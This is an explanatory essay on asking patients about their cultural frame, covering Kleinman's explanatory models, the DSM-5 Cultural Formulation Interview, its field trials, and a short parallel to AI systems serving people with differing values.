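# Asking a user about their cultural frame instead of assuming it: lessons from clinical interviews for AI systems

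## What is a cultural frame, and why ask about it?

People who seek help have their own ideas about what is wrong, what caused it and what would fix it, and these ideas vary with such things as upbringing, religion, work and family. A helper can guess these ideas from the person's apparent background, or ask about them. Since the 1970s, psychiatrists and medical anthropologists have developed structured ways of asking. The best known is the Cultural Formulation Interview (CFI), a set of 16 questions in the "Cultural Formulation" chapter of DSM-5 (2013), the fifth edition of the American Psychiatric Association's manual of mental disorders. Developers of AI systems that talk one to one with people of every background now face a similar choice about whether their systems should guess or ask.

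*Anthropology in the Clinic* (Kleinman and Benson, 2006) describes a case from California in which a paediatrician asked a medical anthropologist for advice about a Mexican man who was not bringing his HIV-positive four-year-old son in regularly for care. The father was also HIV positive, and his wife had died of AIDS a year earlier. The clinicians assumed that he understood the disease in some radically different, Mexican way. In fact he understood HIV and its treatment nearly completely, largely thanks to a local nonprofit organisation. But he drove a bus for very low pay, often on late-night shifts, and had no time for as many visits as the doctors wanted. If the clinic had acted on its assumption, it would have explained HIV to a man who already understood it, and the boy would still have missed his appointments. Asking the father what kept him away would probably have revealed the reason.

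A *cultural frame* is the set of concepts, values and expectations a person uses to understand a problem and judge what would help. The bus driver and his doctors had similar frames, but patients and doctors often don't. Early work on the subject grew out of cases where the frames differed widely and nobody had noticed.

### Disease, illness and explanatory models

That work starts from a distinction between disease and illness. In *Disease and illness*, Eisenberg (1977) wrote that patients suffer illnesses, while doctors diagnose and treat diseases. A disease is an abnormality in the body's structure or function. An illness is what the sick person goes through, including the lost work, the worry and the family's reactions. In *Culture, Illness, and Care*, Kleinman, Eisenberg and Good (1978) argued that the two do not match one to one. Similar organ damage can come with very different amounts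 of pain, and by their figure half of all visits to the doctor were for complaints with no detectable biological basis.

Arthur Kleinman, a psychiatrist and anthropologist, had seen the difference between illness and disease at a healer's shrine in Taiwan. He tried to follow 19 consecutive patients and interviewed 12 of them. Ten called the treatment effective, although one of them had no change in symptoms and another had become markedly worse. The two who called it a failure were the only two with severe acute disorders, a kidney infection and a full depressive syndrome. Kleinman, Eisenberg and Good concluded that the shrine had treated illness but not disease. Twelve people is a very small sample, and politeness towards the healer could explain some of the positive answers, but the two failures are consistent with what the distinction would predict.

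On this account, Western medicine has the opposite weakness. In *The Illness Narratives*, Kleinman recalls a woman with chronic syphilis who had long-term medical complications and had also been shunned and isolated since her diagnosis. He writes that his training had taught him a great deal about the complications but had tended to blind him to the isolation.

*Patients and Healers in the Context of Culture*, by Kleinman, uses the term *explanatory model* for a person's own account of what a problem is, what caused it, how serious it is and how it should be treated. The term is narrower than "cultural frame". People have general beliefs about health before they fall ill, and they draw on those beliefs to put together an explanatory model that helps them cope with a particular episode. A full model covers the cause, when and how the problem began, what is going wrong in the body, the likely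 course, and the treatment. Doctors also have explanatory models, which usually cover most or all of these five points, while patients and families concentrate on whatever seems most pressing to them.

An explanatory model may have very little to do with ethnicity. Kleinman, Eisenberg and Good describe a 60-year-old white Protestant grandmother who was recovering from heart failure at Massachusetts General Hospital when she began making herself vomit and urinating in her bed. The staff found this bizarre and told her to stop, which made her angry. When someone asked her why she did it, she said her doctors had told her that she had "water in the lungs", and she was helping to drain it. She was the wife and daughter of plumbers, and she pictured her chest as connected by two pipes to the mouth and the urethra. A briefing on the health beliefs of white Protestants would not have included this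 idea. She stopped after an explanation with diagrams.

Besides explaining their suffering, people need a way to express it. An *idiom of distress* is a way of expressing suffering that members of a group recognise, such as a bodily complaint or a spiritual phrase. The American Psychiatric Association gives everyday English talk of "nerves" or "depression" as an example, since either word may cover widely different kinds of suffering. Outsiders can easily misread an idiom. A 33-year-old Cantonese-speaking man came to the same Boston hospital with dizziness, weakness, back pain, insomnia and a weight loss of 20 pounds. He denied any emotional complaint and attributed his condition to "wind" and "not enough blood". The medical clinic found nothing, explained almost nothing and gave him no medicine, and he decided not to go back. He accepted psychiatric care only on condition that he would receive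 medication. Antidepressants removed all his symptoms, but he never came to agree with his doctors that he had a depressive syndrome expressed through the body. He told the psychiatrist after his recovery that perhaps antidepressants worked against wind disorders.

### Kleinman's eight questions

Patients rarely volunteer any of this. Kleinman found that they kept their models to themselves, or cut them down to a single phrase, because they feared ridicule. The accounts they gave at home were usually fuller and more accurate than the ones they gave in a clinic. He advised clinicians to begin with general, open-ended questions, to show real interest without judging, and to tell patients that their answers matter for planning treatment. Where the general questions yielded little, he turned to eight more specific ones:

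1. What does the patient call the problem?
2. What does the patient believe brought it on?
3. Why did it begin at that time and not another?
4. What does the sickness do, and by what process?
5. How serious is it, and will it be over soon or last?
6. What about it frightens the patient most?
7. What are the main difficulties it has created?
8. What treatment does the patient think is right, and what results does he or she most want from it?

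The sixth question could have helped a cardiologist whose patient, a 38-year-old university professor with chest pain, refused a diagnosis of angina and insisted that he had a blood clot in the lung. The professor, his wife and a friend all believed that angina meant the end of active life. After a psychiatric consultant learned this and told the cardiologist, the two men could discuss the fear openly, and the professor accepted the diagnosis. Another case in *Culture, Illness, and Care* ended worse. A cardiologist fully explained a retired railroad conductor's heart disease to him but did not find out what he thought about it. The conductor never mentioned his belief that angina and coronary thrombosis exclude each other, so that anyone with the mild disease is safe from the dangerous one. He therefore ignored nearly all of his treatment, and two years later he had a heart attack.

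Kleinman also proposed a way to measure the gap between the patient's model and the doctor's. Each of the five matters scores 0 if patient and doctor agree, 1 for a minor discrepancy and 2 for a major one, for a total between 0 and 10. The item on cause scores 2 if the patient blames a ghost and the doctor an infection, but 1 if the patient blames a virus and the doctor a bacterium. Comparing the totals before and after the consultation shows whether the conversation brought the two models closer. In his pilot studies, it did not always do so. Some patients came away holding both models, some held a distorted version that usually leaned towards their original one, and some held just one of the two. Others had acquired a new model, usually from a new source of information.

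Kleinman acknowledged that patients' explanatory models lie partly outside their awareness. The models are also vague, carry several meanings at once and change often, so what a patient tells a doctor is only a partial report of ideas that are still changing. Almost thirty years after the first papers, Kleinman and Benson complained of seeing clinicians and students treat a patient's model as a measurement, like haemoglobin, and end the conversation there instead of using the model to begin it.

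### The trait list and the case against it

In the United States, meanwhile, medical schools and hospitals had taken up a different remedy, *cultural competence*. It became prominent in the 1980s as a way to bridge the distance between middle-class, often white clinicians and patients unlike them, according to *The CARE (Curiosity, Attentiveness, Respect and Responsiveness, and Embodiment) Model* (2023). Its teachers often assumed that the clinicians' problem was ignorance of other groups and that information would fix it. In its crudest form, this produced what Kleinman and Benson call the "trait list approach", a set of known facts about what members of a group believe, with do's and don'ts for treating them.

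A list is appealing because it is easy to teach and quick to apply, and the clinician can read it before the patient arrives. Knowledge about groups can also be useful. Kleinman, Eisenberg and Good said they could make sense of the man with "wind", whose behaviour looked irrational to people unfamiliar with Chinese illness categories, because they knew those categories. But he had raised wind himself, and what the doctors knew about China helped them understand his answer. Such knowledge becomes a problem when clinicians use it in place of the patient's answer.

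Kleinman and Benson first object that members of a group differ from one another. Their example is the maxim that Chinese people eat pork and Jews do not. Millions of Chinese people are vegetarians or Muslims, and one of them is a Jew who loves pork. People within an ethnic group differ by generation, gender, class, politics, religion and personality, so even a generalisation that holds on average will be wrong about many individuals.

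Groups also change. The same essay describes "Miss Lin", a 24-year-old exchange student from China who broke off treatment in the United States because her clinicians used the words "anxiety disorder" and "depressive disorder". One of her cousins was in hospital with chronic mental illness, and the stigma in her family was so strong that she could not conceive of having a mental disorder herself. She pointed out that people in China would speak of neurasthenia, an older diagnosis of nervous exhaustion, or of a stress-related condition. An anthropologist urged the clinicians to approach her again under that label, and they did. The essay warns against turning her story into a rule about Chinese patients, since many Chinese people now accept a diagnosis of depression.

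Some problems are not cultural at all, or only slightly, as with the bus driver. *The voices not heard* (Claus, Braakman and colleagues, 2025) describes the use of the CFI with asylum seekers in Belgium and analyses 25 of the interviews. The participants were aged 18 to 29, mostly men, and came from countries such as Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria and Somalia. They spoke of past violence and loss, but also of crowded reception centres, the fear of deportation and the length of the asylum procedure, which they saw as a major source of their suffering. They tended to regard their distress as a normal reaction to their circumstances. The interview asks directly about stresses, so it invites such answers. Reading about Afghan beliefs about spirits would have done little to prepare a clinician for them.

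Jenks (2011) reports that anthropologists also criticize such training for leading clinicians to see culture only in exotic "Others" and eventually to blame patients' worse health on their difference. In the bus driver's case, that would have meant blaming Mexican beliefs for the effects of low pay and night shifts.

Kleinman and Benson instead propose that the clinician act as a kind of ethnographer, trying to learn how life looks from inside a particular setting. The clinician asks whether ethnicity matters to this patient before assuming that it does and, in their example, asks "What do you call this problem?" rather than what Mexicans call it. For the busiest clinicians, they reduce the method to asking patients what matters most to them in their illness and its treatment. They point out that no robust research had shown that systematic attention to culture improves care, which counts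 against their own proposal as much as against the trait list. They support their proposal with reasoning and a few well-chosen cases.

### Culture in DSM-5

By 2013 the American Psychiatric Association's official manual reflected much of this criticism. The Association defines culture as the systems of knowledge, concepts, rules and practices that people learn and pass on across generations, including language, religion, family structure, rituals, customs, and moral and legal systems. It adds that cultures keep changing, and that most people now live among several and draw on them to form an identity and make sense of what happens to them. It therefore warns against treating groups as sets of fixed traits.

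By this definition everyone has a culture, including the psychiatrist. For the interview, the manual counts occupational groups and military veterans among the groups that shape a person's outlook, alongside ethnic and faith communities. It recommends the CFI for any patient in any clinical setting, whatever the background of either party, because two people who seem to share a culture may still differ in ways that affect care. *An Introduction to the Cultural Formulation Interview* (2015) gives age, class, gender and occupation as examples of such differences, and notes that clinicians who ask people about their identity don't have to guess it. The plumber's wife and the professor would both have been eligible, as would a patient who explains her troubles by calling herself a "highly sensitive person", a label that *Approaching "highly sensitive person" as a cultural concept of distress*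 (2023) examines with the same interview. The manual acknowledges that many of its own diagnoses began as cultural syndromes and spread because clinicians and researchers found them useful.

### The same choice for an AI system

An AI system that talks to strangers is in much the same position as the clinicians in California, but it has less information. It may have only the language of a message, a name, the mention of a town or a religious phrase. It can infer a frame from these or ask about it, and if it does neither, its reply still rests on somebody's assumptions. *PLURAL* (2026), which introduces a dataset of values drawn from surveys in 92 countries, cites findings that language models built for particular regions are often "fluent but foreign", with the local grammar and American values. A Spanish-speaking father who writes that he keeps missing his son's appointments could thus get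 advice meant for an imagined American or an imagined Mexican, when he needs a clinic that opens on Sundays. Like a clinician, the system has to limit its questions, because someone who has typed one line to a chatbot will not answer sixteen of them. The wider aim is *pluralistic alignment*, which means building AI systems that serve people with differing values rather than one averaged set of values. It starts from the idea, as *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) puts it, that human opinions and values fundamentally vary.

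## How does a clinician elicit a patient's cultural frame?

*Elicitation* means finding out a person's cultural frame by asking, rather than inferring it from the groups they belong to. A clinician who uses the Cultural Formulation Interview begins the assessment with its 16 open questions, then turns to symptoms and medical history. According to *The Core and Informant Cultural Formulation Interviews in DSM-5* (Aggarwal, Jiménez-Solomon and colleagues, 2016), the interview's designers allowed 15 to 20 minutes for it so that the whole assessment would still fit into an hour. *EPA guidance on cultural competence training* (European Psychiatric Association, 2026) gives a training time of around one hour for clinicians learning the method.

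### From a list of topics to a list of questions

The interview grew out of the Outline for Cultural Formulation, which the American Psychiatric Association published in the previous edition of its manual, DSM-IV, in 1994. Lewis-Fernández, Aggarwal and colleagues (2014), in *Culture and Psychiatric Evaluation*, trace its history. A group sponsored by the US National Institute of Mental Health drew up the Outline in the early 1990s and divided it into four topics:

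- the patient's cultural identity
- the patient's explanations of the illness
- the stresses and supports in the patient's life, and how well he or she copes with daily activities
- the relationship between patient and clinician

In a fifth part, the clinician summarized what the first four meant for diagnosis and treatment. The group wanted clinicians to write something like a miniature ethnography of one person.

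But the Outline contained no questions, so psychiatrists had to work out for themselves how to ask about a patient's identity, which patients to ask and when. Physicians who used the Outline with 75 patients in Spain reported better communication, but they also complained that it took too much time, repeated the standard assessment and didn't help them draw out cultural information. Clinicians in Canada, the Netherlands, Sweden, the United States, the United Kingdom and Denmark wrote their own question lists and interviews, which took between 30 and 90 minutes. At a consultation service in Montreal, 30% of clinicians found the local version too long, and 27% felt it missed important information.

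For DSM-5, the Association set up a Cross-Cultural Issues Subgroup, which included most of the people who had written these earlier interviews. All six national versions covered the patient's name for the illness, its causes, the treatment the patient expected and the use of traditional healers. Only two covered how the patient describes the problem to family and friends, and only one covered what troubles the patient most. The subgroup included both topics in its own 14-question draft, which it tested at clinics in six countries between November 2011 and November 2012.

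The subgroup used the results to write the final 16 questions. Clinicians in the trial complained most often that they could not see how the draft met the need for a cultural assessment. The subgroup therefore added a definition of culture, a list of situations that call for the interview and a note on the purpose of each question. It also removed repetition and rewrote one question that had made some clinicians uncomfortable. The Outline is still the framework for the interview, and *Efficacy pilot study of the DSM-5 Cultural Formulation Interview* (2026) notes that the Outline was revised for DSM-5 and again for the later text revision, DSM-5-TR.

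The subgroup also changed the order of topics. The Outline begins with the patient's identity, but the interview begins with the problem, as any medical visit does. Some members had feared that patients would not understand why a stranger was asking about their background before asking what was wrong.

### What is wrong, in the patient's words

Before asking any questions, the clinician explains that the aim is to hear the patient's own experience and ideas, and that there are no right or wrong answers. This assurance is meant to reduce the fear of ridicule that kept Kleinman's patients from sharing their ideas. By giving it, the clinician also acknowledges that the patient's account may differ from the medical one.

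In Question 1, the clinician asks what has brought the patient in. This is an ordinary opening for a doctor, and it lets the patient start anywhere. Many people will start with medical terms because they are talking to a doctor. If a patient says little or offers only a word like "depression", the clinician says that people often understand their problems in their own way, which may or may not match how doctors describe them, and asks how the patient would describe the problem.

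In question 2, the clinician asks how the patient would describe the problem to family, friends or other people in the community. Aggarwal and colleagues point out that patients may still be holding back, deliberately or not, whatever they expect a clinician to find strange. Imagining a different audience makes these things easier to mention. A man who would feel foolish telling a psychiatrist that someone has cursed him can say that he and his brother talk about the problem as a curse, without having to say whether he believes it.

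Question 3 is about what troubles the patient most. The answer shows what is at stake for the patient and how serious the problem seems to them, and it may not be the symptom a clinician would have picked. In a video that accompanies the chapter by Aggarwal and colleagues, a young woman of Panamanian background who is worried about starting college says that her dead grandmother's voice keeps telling her to go to Panama and start her life over. Many clinicians would concentrate on the voice, but when the interviewer asks what troubles her most, she says that nobody is taking her seriously. This gives the clinician a second problem to work on, her estrangement from the people around her. Aggarwal and colleagues think a standard interview could have picked up the voice but would probably have missed the estrangement, unless it included a long social history.

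### Causes, support and identity

The next seven questions cover causes, support, stress and identity. In question 4, the clinician asks why the patient thinks this is happening and what has caused it. The printed question contains a blank, marked "[PROBLEM]", which the clinician fills with the patient's own term, such as "depression", "the baby blues", or worry about the rent, the electricity and the phone bill. The clinician keeps using that term for the rest of the interview, and so can use a patient's idiom of distress without having known it beforehand.

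If the patient needs help with the question, the clinician can add that some people blame such a problem on bad things that have happened to them, trouble with other people, a physical illness, a spiritual reason or something else. A patient who suspects a spiritual cause then has less reason to hide it, because the clinician has mentioned one in a neutral tone alongside several ordinary ones. The prompt could also suggest an answer to someone who had none, but the interview reduces that risk by starting with the open question and offering several quite different causes at once.

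The patient's explanation can affect the choice of treatment. *An Introduction to the Cultural Formulation Interview* says that patients who blame difficult relationships may not want medication, while those who believe they biologically inherited an illness may be more open to it. But in an earlier study at the Montreal service, which used an interview based on the Outline, explanations added less to the final assessment than the other topics did. Lewis-Fernández and colleagues suggest that patients often hold several explanations at once and are reluctant to offer one that differs from what they think the clinician expects. The researchers still advised keeping the topic because it sometimes yields crucial information.

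In question 5, the clinician asks what the patient's family, friends or community think the cause is. The woman in the video answers that they do not understand what is going on and think she is crazy. This suggests that people in her circle do not regard such an experience as normal, which helps the clinician judge whether the voice is a symptom. In another family, relatives might describe a visit from a dead grandmother as ordinary and even welcome, and the clinician would have to be more careful about treating it as a symptom. In questions 6 and 7, the clinician asks what makes the problem better, such as support from family or friends, and what makes it worse, such as money or family trouble.

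Identity comes up only at question 8. The clinician first explains what the word might cover, such as the communities a person belongs to, languages, family origins, race, gender, sexual orientation and faith. The patient then says which aspects matter most. In the field trial, one man first described himself as Cuban but then explained that being a Christian did more to help him make sense of his suffering. The woman in the video talks about her family, especially her brothers and her grandmother, and doesn't name her gender or her Panamanian background as most important.

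In question 9, the clinician asks whether any part of this identity makes a difference to the problem. If the patient says no, the clinician has no grounds for planning special care around it. Question 10 is about other difficulties that come from the person's background, such as immigration status, expectations about men and women, or conflict between generations. These may limit what the patient can manage even if they have little to do with the illness. Some people dislike this part of the interview, and refugees in particular may be suspicious of it.

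### What the patient has already tried

People look for most of their help outside the medical system, so a clinician who asks only about earlier treatment will miss much of what a patient has done. In question 11, the clinician asks how the patient has coped alone. In question 12, the clinician asks about treatment, advice or healing from anyone else, and mentions doctors, helpers and healers together. Like the list of causes in question 4, this makes a visit to a healer easier to admit. The clinician can then ask which kinds of help were useful and which were not.

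Some answers show what help a treatment plan should protect. One patient said that when the voices he heard got worse, he found most comfort in church meetings for people his own age. A clinician who knows this can avoid booking appointments during the meetings. Other answers reveal a remedy that conflicts with psychiatric care, which the patient may not have considered a treatment worth mentioning.

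In question 13, the clinician asks whether anything has kept the patient from getting help, and can offer examples such as money, work, family commitments, stigma, discrimination, or a lack of services that understand the patient's language or background. This question would have helped the California clinic with the bus driver.

### What the patient wants now

In question 14, the clinician asks what help the patient thinks would be most useful now. An Afghan man in the Belgian study by Claus and colleagues told his interviewer that just talking was not enough and that he thought he needed medication. A clinician may still decide that talking is the better treatment, but would know that the man needs a reason to try it. In question 15, the clinician asks what help family, friends or others have suggested. Relatives affect whether a patient comes to appointments and takes medicine at home,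 so it helps to learn early if a wife or brother has a different treatment in mind.

The designers had the most trouble with question 16. In the trial version, clinicians had to ask whether anything about their own background might make it difficult for them to understand or help the patient. Many found this too direct and expected it to cause discomfort. In the final version, the clinician says that doctors and patients sometimes misunderstand each other because they have different backgrounds or expectations, then asks whether this has worried the patient and what would help. The new wording is easier on both of them because it is about doctors and patients in general, but it is also easier for a worried patient to dismiss by saying no. Aggarwal and colleagues argue that the question is useful even then, because the patient learns that the clinician is open to the subject and may bring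 it up themselves at a later visit.

The clinician then moves on to the standard assessment. When writing up the case under the Outline's headings, the clinician ends with what the American Psychiatric Association calls the overall cultural assessment, a summary of what the earlier parts imply for diagnosis, management and treatment. The interview gives no formula for this summary, so it depends heavily on the clinician's judgement.

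Clinicians may also rephrase the questions, change their order, or ask a few at the first visit and save others until the patient is more stable. *An Introduction to the Cultural Formulation Interview* reports some experience of using the interview even in psychiatric emergency rooms, where safety comes first. Although the designers recommend it for everyone, they identify five situations in which it matters most:

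- The clinician does not know the patient's culture well.
- The symptoms do not clearly fit the diagnostic criteria.
- The clinician cannot tell how severe the problem is, for instance whether a statement is a delusion or a strong belief that is common where the patient comes from.
- Patient and clinician disagree about treatment.
- The patient has stopped following the treatment or taking much part in it.

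In the last two situations, treatment has often already begun, so the clinician can also use the interview to find out why a plan is failing.

### Asking relatives, and asking more

Some patients cannot give a coherent account of themselves because they are small children or have dementia, severe paranoia or catatonia (a state in which a person may stop moving or speaking). For these patients, the subgroup wrote an informant version of the interview, which the clinician uses with a relative, friend or carer. It is also useful when the patient's own answers are vague or contradictory, when a relative makes the decisions about care, when the patient wants the family involved, or when treatment has stalled.

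An informant's answers cannot replace the patient's. Aggarwal and colleagues describe an older Vietnamese man with depression who is most comfortable speaking Vietnamese and comes to the clinic with an adult child who speaks English and has adopted Anglo-European values. The two may explain the depression quite differently, and a hurried clinician could easily take the child's account as the family's view. When accounts conflict, Aggarwal and colleagues suggest presenting both without judgement, along with the medical view, and trying to negotiate an understanding that everyone can at least partly share. If this fails, the clinician records the differences, which may help predict where the treatment plan will have problems.

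The clinician also has to talk with the patient before involving a relative. The patient may be ashamed, may not want to burden the family, or may be in conflict with the relative who came along. When a patient insists on having relatives in the room and defers to them, the clinician may need to arrange some time alone with the patient, in case there is abuse or something else the patient cannot raise in front of them.

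For topics that need more than one or two questions, there are 12 supplementary modules. Eight of them expand on parts of the main interview:

- explanatory models
- level of functioning
- social network
- stresses in the patient's life
- spirituality, religion and moral traditions
- cultural identity
- coping and help-seeking
- the relationship between patient and clinician

The other four are for school-age children and adolescents, older adults, immigrants and refugees, and caregivers. Lewis-Fernández and colleagues compare the arrangement to a telescope, which the clinician extends as far as the case requires. *Unlocking asylum seekers' voices*, the protocol for the Belgian project, describes a plan to add three modules. The researchers chose those on explanatory models and cultural identity because they bore on the main research question, and the one on immigrants and refugees to get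 a proper account of each person's migration. The subgroup did not have the time or money to include the modules or the informant version in the field trial, so both went into use with less testing than the 16 questions.

### Interviews built for research

Other interviews, used mostly in research, explore explanatory models in more depth. The Explanatory Model Interview Catalogue (EMIC) came out of cultural epidemiology, which studies how the experience and meaning of illness vary between populations. Researchers can analyse its results both as stories and as numbers. Experience with it later influenced the Short Explanatory Model Interview (SEMI), a briefer tool for clinical use.

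The McGill Illness Narrative Interview (MINI) grew out of doubts about the idea of an explanatory model. Anthropologists had found that people often talk about being ill without reasoning from cause to effect. They may recount a sequence of events close together in time without claiming that one caused another. They may also reason from a *prototype*, an earlier illness, their own or someone else's, which they use as a pattern for the present one. The MINI therefore has separate parts for the sequence of events, prototypes and explanatory models. When researchers used it with people who had medically unexplained symptoms, they found three kinds of explanation. Some people only named a condition ("it's nerves"), some gave a cause ("it's nerves, from the divorce"), and some described a process ("the worry tightens my chest and I can't get air").

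| Interview | Purpose | Length | Form of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanatory Model Interview Catalogue | Research on how populations experience and explain illness | Varies, as researchers adapt it to the setting | Narratives, with coded answers that researchers can count |
| McGill Illness Narrative Interview | Research on how people reason about their illness | Long, with three main parts | Free narrative, which researchers code afterwards |
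| Short Explanatory Model Interview | Clinical use | Short by design | Brief open answers |
| Cultural Formulation Interview | Diagnosis and treatment planning | 15 to 20 minutes | Open answers, which the clinician summarises |

Claus and colleagues consider the EMIC and the MINI useful for research but rather complex for clinical use. The 16 questions go into somewhat less depth. None of them is about prototypes, for example, so a clinician can explore these only through the module on explanatory models or if the patient happens to mention one. A short interview also gives people less time to change their account. Lewis-Fernández and colleagues note that accounts can shift even within one long interview, as trust grows and memories return.

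### One patient, from referral to care plan

Teresa is an invented patient, and her answers are tidier than most real ones would be. She is 46 and cleans hospital wards at night. Her family doctor has referred her to the hospital's psychiatric clinic with exhaustion, poor sleep and a tight chest. Her heart tests were normal. The doctor suspects depression and prescribed an antidepressant, which she stopped taking. In the referral letter, the doctor also notes that she is Portuguese and Catholic. Based on the letter alone, the clinic would restart the antidepressant, stress the importance of taking it, and book her into a Portuguese-speaking women's group that meets in a church hall on Tuesday mornings.

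Teresa first says that she can't sleep. When the clinician asks how she would put it to her sister, she says that "the weight" has come, and that her sister would know at once what she meant because their mother had it too. She worries most about ending up like her mother, who stopped leaving the house in her last years. The clinician writes down "the weight" and uses the phrase from then on.

When the clinician asks about the cause, she has no answer at first. The clinician mentions that some people blame events, their health or a spiritual reason, and she then says she missed her mother's funeral because she could not get leave, and the weight came the same month. Part of her thinks it is a punishment. Her sister blames the night shifts. Phone calls with her sister make it better and the rent makes it worse. The most important part of her identity is being the eldest daughter, who is supposed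 to hold the family together. She has not been to mass for years. Being Portuguese matters mainly because the local community is small and she does not want people in it to know her business.

Teresa has been taking St John's wort, a herbal remedy for low mood, to cope. She buys it at a pharmacy and did not think to mention it to her doctor. She took the antidepressant for four days, then stopped because an uncle had become dependent on sleeping pills. She has missed two appointments because they were in the morning, when she sleeps after work.

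She now wants to sleep, and to visit her mother's grave in August. Her sister wants her to move to the day shift. In reply to the last question, about misunderstandings between doctors and patients, she asks whether the clinic will tell her manager, since the clinic is part of the hospital where she works. The clinician had been wondering about differences of nationality and religion, and had not thought about her manager.

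After the standard assessment, the clinician agrees with the family doctor that Teresa has depression, but changes almost everything else in the plan. The clinician tells her that the clinic will not share anything with her manager without her permission. Teresa has to come off St John's wort safely before starting the antidepressant, because taking both can cause a dangerous excess of serotonin. When they discuss the antidepressant again, the clinician begins with her uncle, then explains how it differs from his sleeping pills and why she should still not stop it suddenly. Teresa has individual late-afternoon sessions about her mother's death instead of joining the women's group, where she would have met her neighbours. With her consent, the clinician writes to the hospital's occupational health service in support of day shifts and leave in August.

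The clinician neither agrees nor argues with the idea of a punishment, and plans to ask about it at the next visit using questions from the module on spirituality. Teresa would like her sister to join part of that visit by phone, so the clinician will use the informant version with the sister. They also agree that if Teresa starts finding reasons to stay indoors on her days off, she will call the clinic without waiting for her next appointment.

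## Do patients and clinicians accept the interview, and how often is it used?

Before the American Psychiatric Association put the interview into DSM-5, the subgroup used its field trial of the 14-question draft to find out whether busy clinics could manage so many open questions and whether patients would mind answering them. Lewis-Fernández, Aggarwal and colleagues published the full results in 2017 in *Feasibility, acceptability and clinical utility of the Cultural Formulation Interview*, which covered 318 patients and 75 clinicians at 11 sites in Canada, India, Kenya, the Netherlands, Peru and the United States.

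### Ratings from six countries

The clinicians had two hours of training, in which they reviewed the guidelines, watched a video and practised with a coach. They then interviewed patients they had never met and went straight on to the usual diagnostic assessment. Afterwards, patient and clinician each filled in a short questionnaire about feasibility (whether a clinic can do this), acceptability (whether people like it) and clinical utility (whether it helps). Answers ran from −2 ("strongly disagree") to +2 ("strongly agree") with no neutral option, so a group that all ticked "agree" would score 1. Every patient in the trial had the interview, and nobody rated an ordinary intake for comparison.

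Patients gave the interview average scores between 1.26 and 1.33. Clinicians gave it lower scores, with 0.98 for acceptability, 0.93 for utility and 0.75 for feasibility. Only the difference in feasibility was statistically significant. Research assistants also spoke with patients and clinicians after each session and found the same pattern. Clinicians criticised the interview's feasibility in 107 of 318 conversations, and patients did so in 26. Some clinicians called the order of the questions "jumbled" or worried about the time. One patient said the interview had felt like talking to someone familiar, but others became upset by what they had to talk about.

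The patients were a varied group. In Canada, 32 of the 33 came from abroad, while in Peru none did. But the trial excluded anyone who needed an interpreter, because interpreters might add cultural information of their own. It also excluded anyone who was acutely suicidal, intoxicated or seriously impaired by a condition such as dementia. These patients are among those with whom clinicians would find the interview hardest. The sites were also favourable to the interview, since each had a lead investigator from the subgroup. Lewis-Fernández and colleagues acknowledge that such clinics may pay more attention to culture than most.

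### How far to trust the patients' scores

Each score is an average over several statements, which makes sense only if the statements measure more or less the same thing. Researchers check this with a statistic called Cronbach's alpha. For a scale with *k* statements,

α = *k*/(*k* − 1) × (1 − sum of the variances of the single statements ÷ variance of the total score)

If people who agree with one statement tend to agree with the others, their total scores vary widely and alpha approaches 1. If the answers are unrelated, the variances add up, the fraction equals 1 and alpha is 0. Lewis-Fernández and colleagues looked for faulty statements wherever alpha fell below 0.70. The patients' utility scale reached 0.82, but their feasibility scale reached only 0.18 and their acceptability scale 0.17. Each scale had three statements, so the two low values imply an average correlation between answers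 of about 0.07, which is close to none.

The trouble came from two negatively worded statements: that the questions took more time than the patient wanted, and that they were too personal. A patient who ticks "agree" for every statement, out of politeness or haste, criticises the interview in these two and praises it in the rest. Patients who misread the negative wording would produce the same result. A patient could also reasonably find the questions easy to understand but too long, in which case the statements should not have shared a scale.

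The researchers dropped both statements. Alpha rose to 0.45 and 0.48, which is still low. The patients' scores of 1.33 for feasibility and 1.27 for acceptability are therefore each based on only two statements, all favourably worded, and no longer reflect two obvious objections to a long and intimate interview. Their score of 1.26 for utility is a sounder measurement. The finding that patients thought the questions easier to understand than clinicians thought they were is also sounder, because it comes from a single statement and does not depend on alpha.

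### What it costs in time

The researchers also timed the recordings. The interview took 23.4 minutes on average, out of an intake of 54.1 minutes. That is longer than the 15 to 20 minutes its designers had allowed, and than the 20 or so that *EPA guidance on cultural competence training* gives for the final version. The length varied between clinics. In Kenya the interview took 29.2 minutes of a 37.6-minute intake, more than three quarters of it, while in the Netherlands it took 18.8 minutes of 88.2, or about a fifth.

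Clinicians got faster with practice, mostly after one interview. Their first interview averaged 26.4 minutes and their second 22.2, and later ones took about as long as the second. The whole intake shortened more gradually, from 62.7 minutes to 50.4 by the sixth patient or later, close to the 45 to 50 minutes usual in the United States. Clinicians' feasibility ratings rose from 0.59 to 0.96 over the same interviews, while their ratings of acceptability and utility hardly changed. Only 18 clinicians did a sixth interview, and they may have been the most enthusiastic, but the reductions in time remained after the researchers adjusted for differences between clinicians and sites.

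The trial cannot show how much time the interview adds, because nobody timed intakes without it. Any clinician would ask what has brought the patient in and what treatment they have had before, so part of the 23 minutes replaces other questions. A clinic that sees four new patients a day would spend about an hour and a half on the interview. It would also need time to write up the answers, and the recordings do not include that time.

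### Stockholm and a Norwegian ward

The field trial tested a draft of the interview with clinicians who were new to it. Wallin, Dahlin and colleagues (2020) studied the final 16-question version in *Patients' and clinicians' experiences of the DSM-5 Cultural Formulation Interview*. Fifteen clinicians interviewed 114 new patients over almost two years at a psychiatric clinic in western Stockholm, where three quarters of patients have an immigrant background. The patients then received a revised questionnaire. It kept the statement about the interview taking too much time, but replaced the acceptability scale with one that asked patients to make a single mark between "too personal" and "good, helped me tell my story".

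Only 57 patients returned it. Their ratings were favourable, at 0.98 for utility, 1.07 for feasibility and 8.3 out of 10 for the questions overall. On the whole they disagreed that the interview had taken too long, which partly answers the doubt about the field trial's missing statements. Eight said that some questions made them uncomfortable. One did not understand the question about identity. Another disliked the question about background, fearing that people would think badly of someone who had "become rather Swedish".

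The clinicians liked the interview more than those in the field trial did, and said that it made them listen more and helped patients raise things they had never told anyone. But they rated the statement that patients understood the questions easily at −0.07 on average, the only negative average in the study, while patients rated the matching statement at 1.04. The missing forms may explain some of the difference. The clinic offered the questionnaire in 12 languages and used interpreters with 22 patients, yet every form that came back was in Swedish. The patients who struggled most with the questions were probably also the least likely to fill in a form about them. The clinicians thought the wording was too abstract for some patients, particularly those with little education or psychosis, and hard to convey through an interpreter. They also found the interview hard to fit into the day and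 said it gave them more to document.

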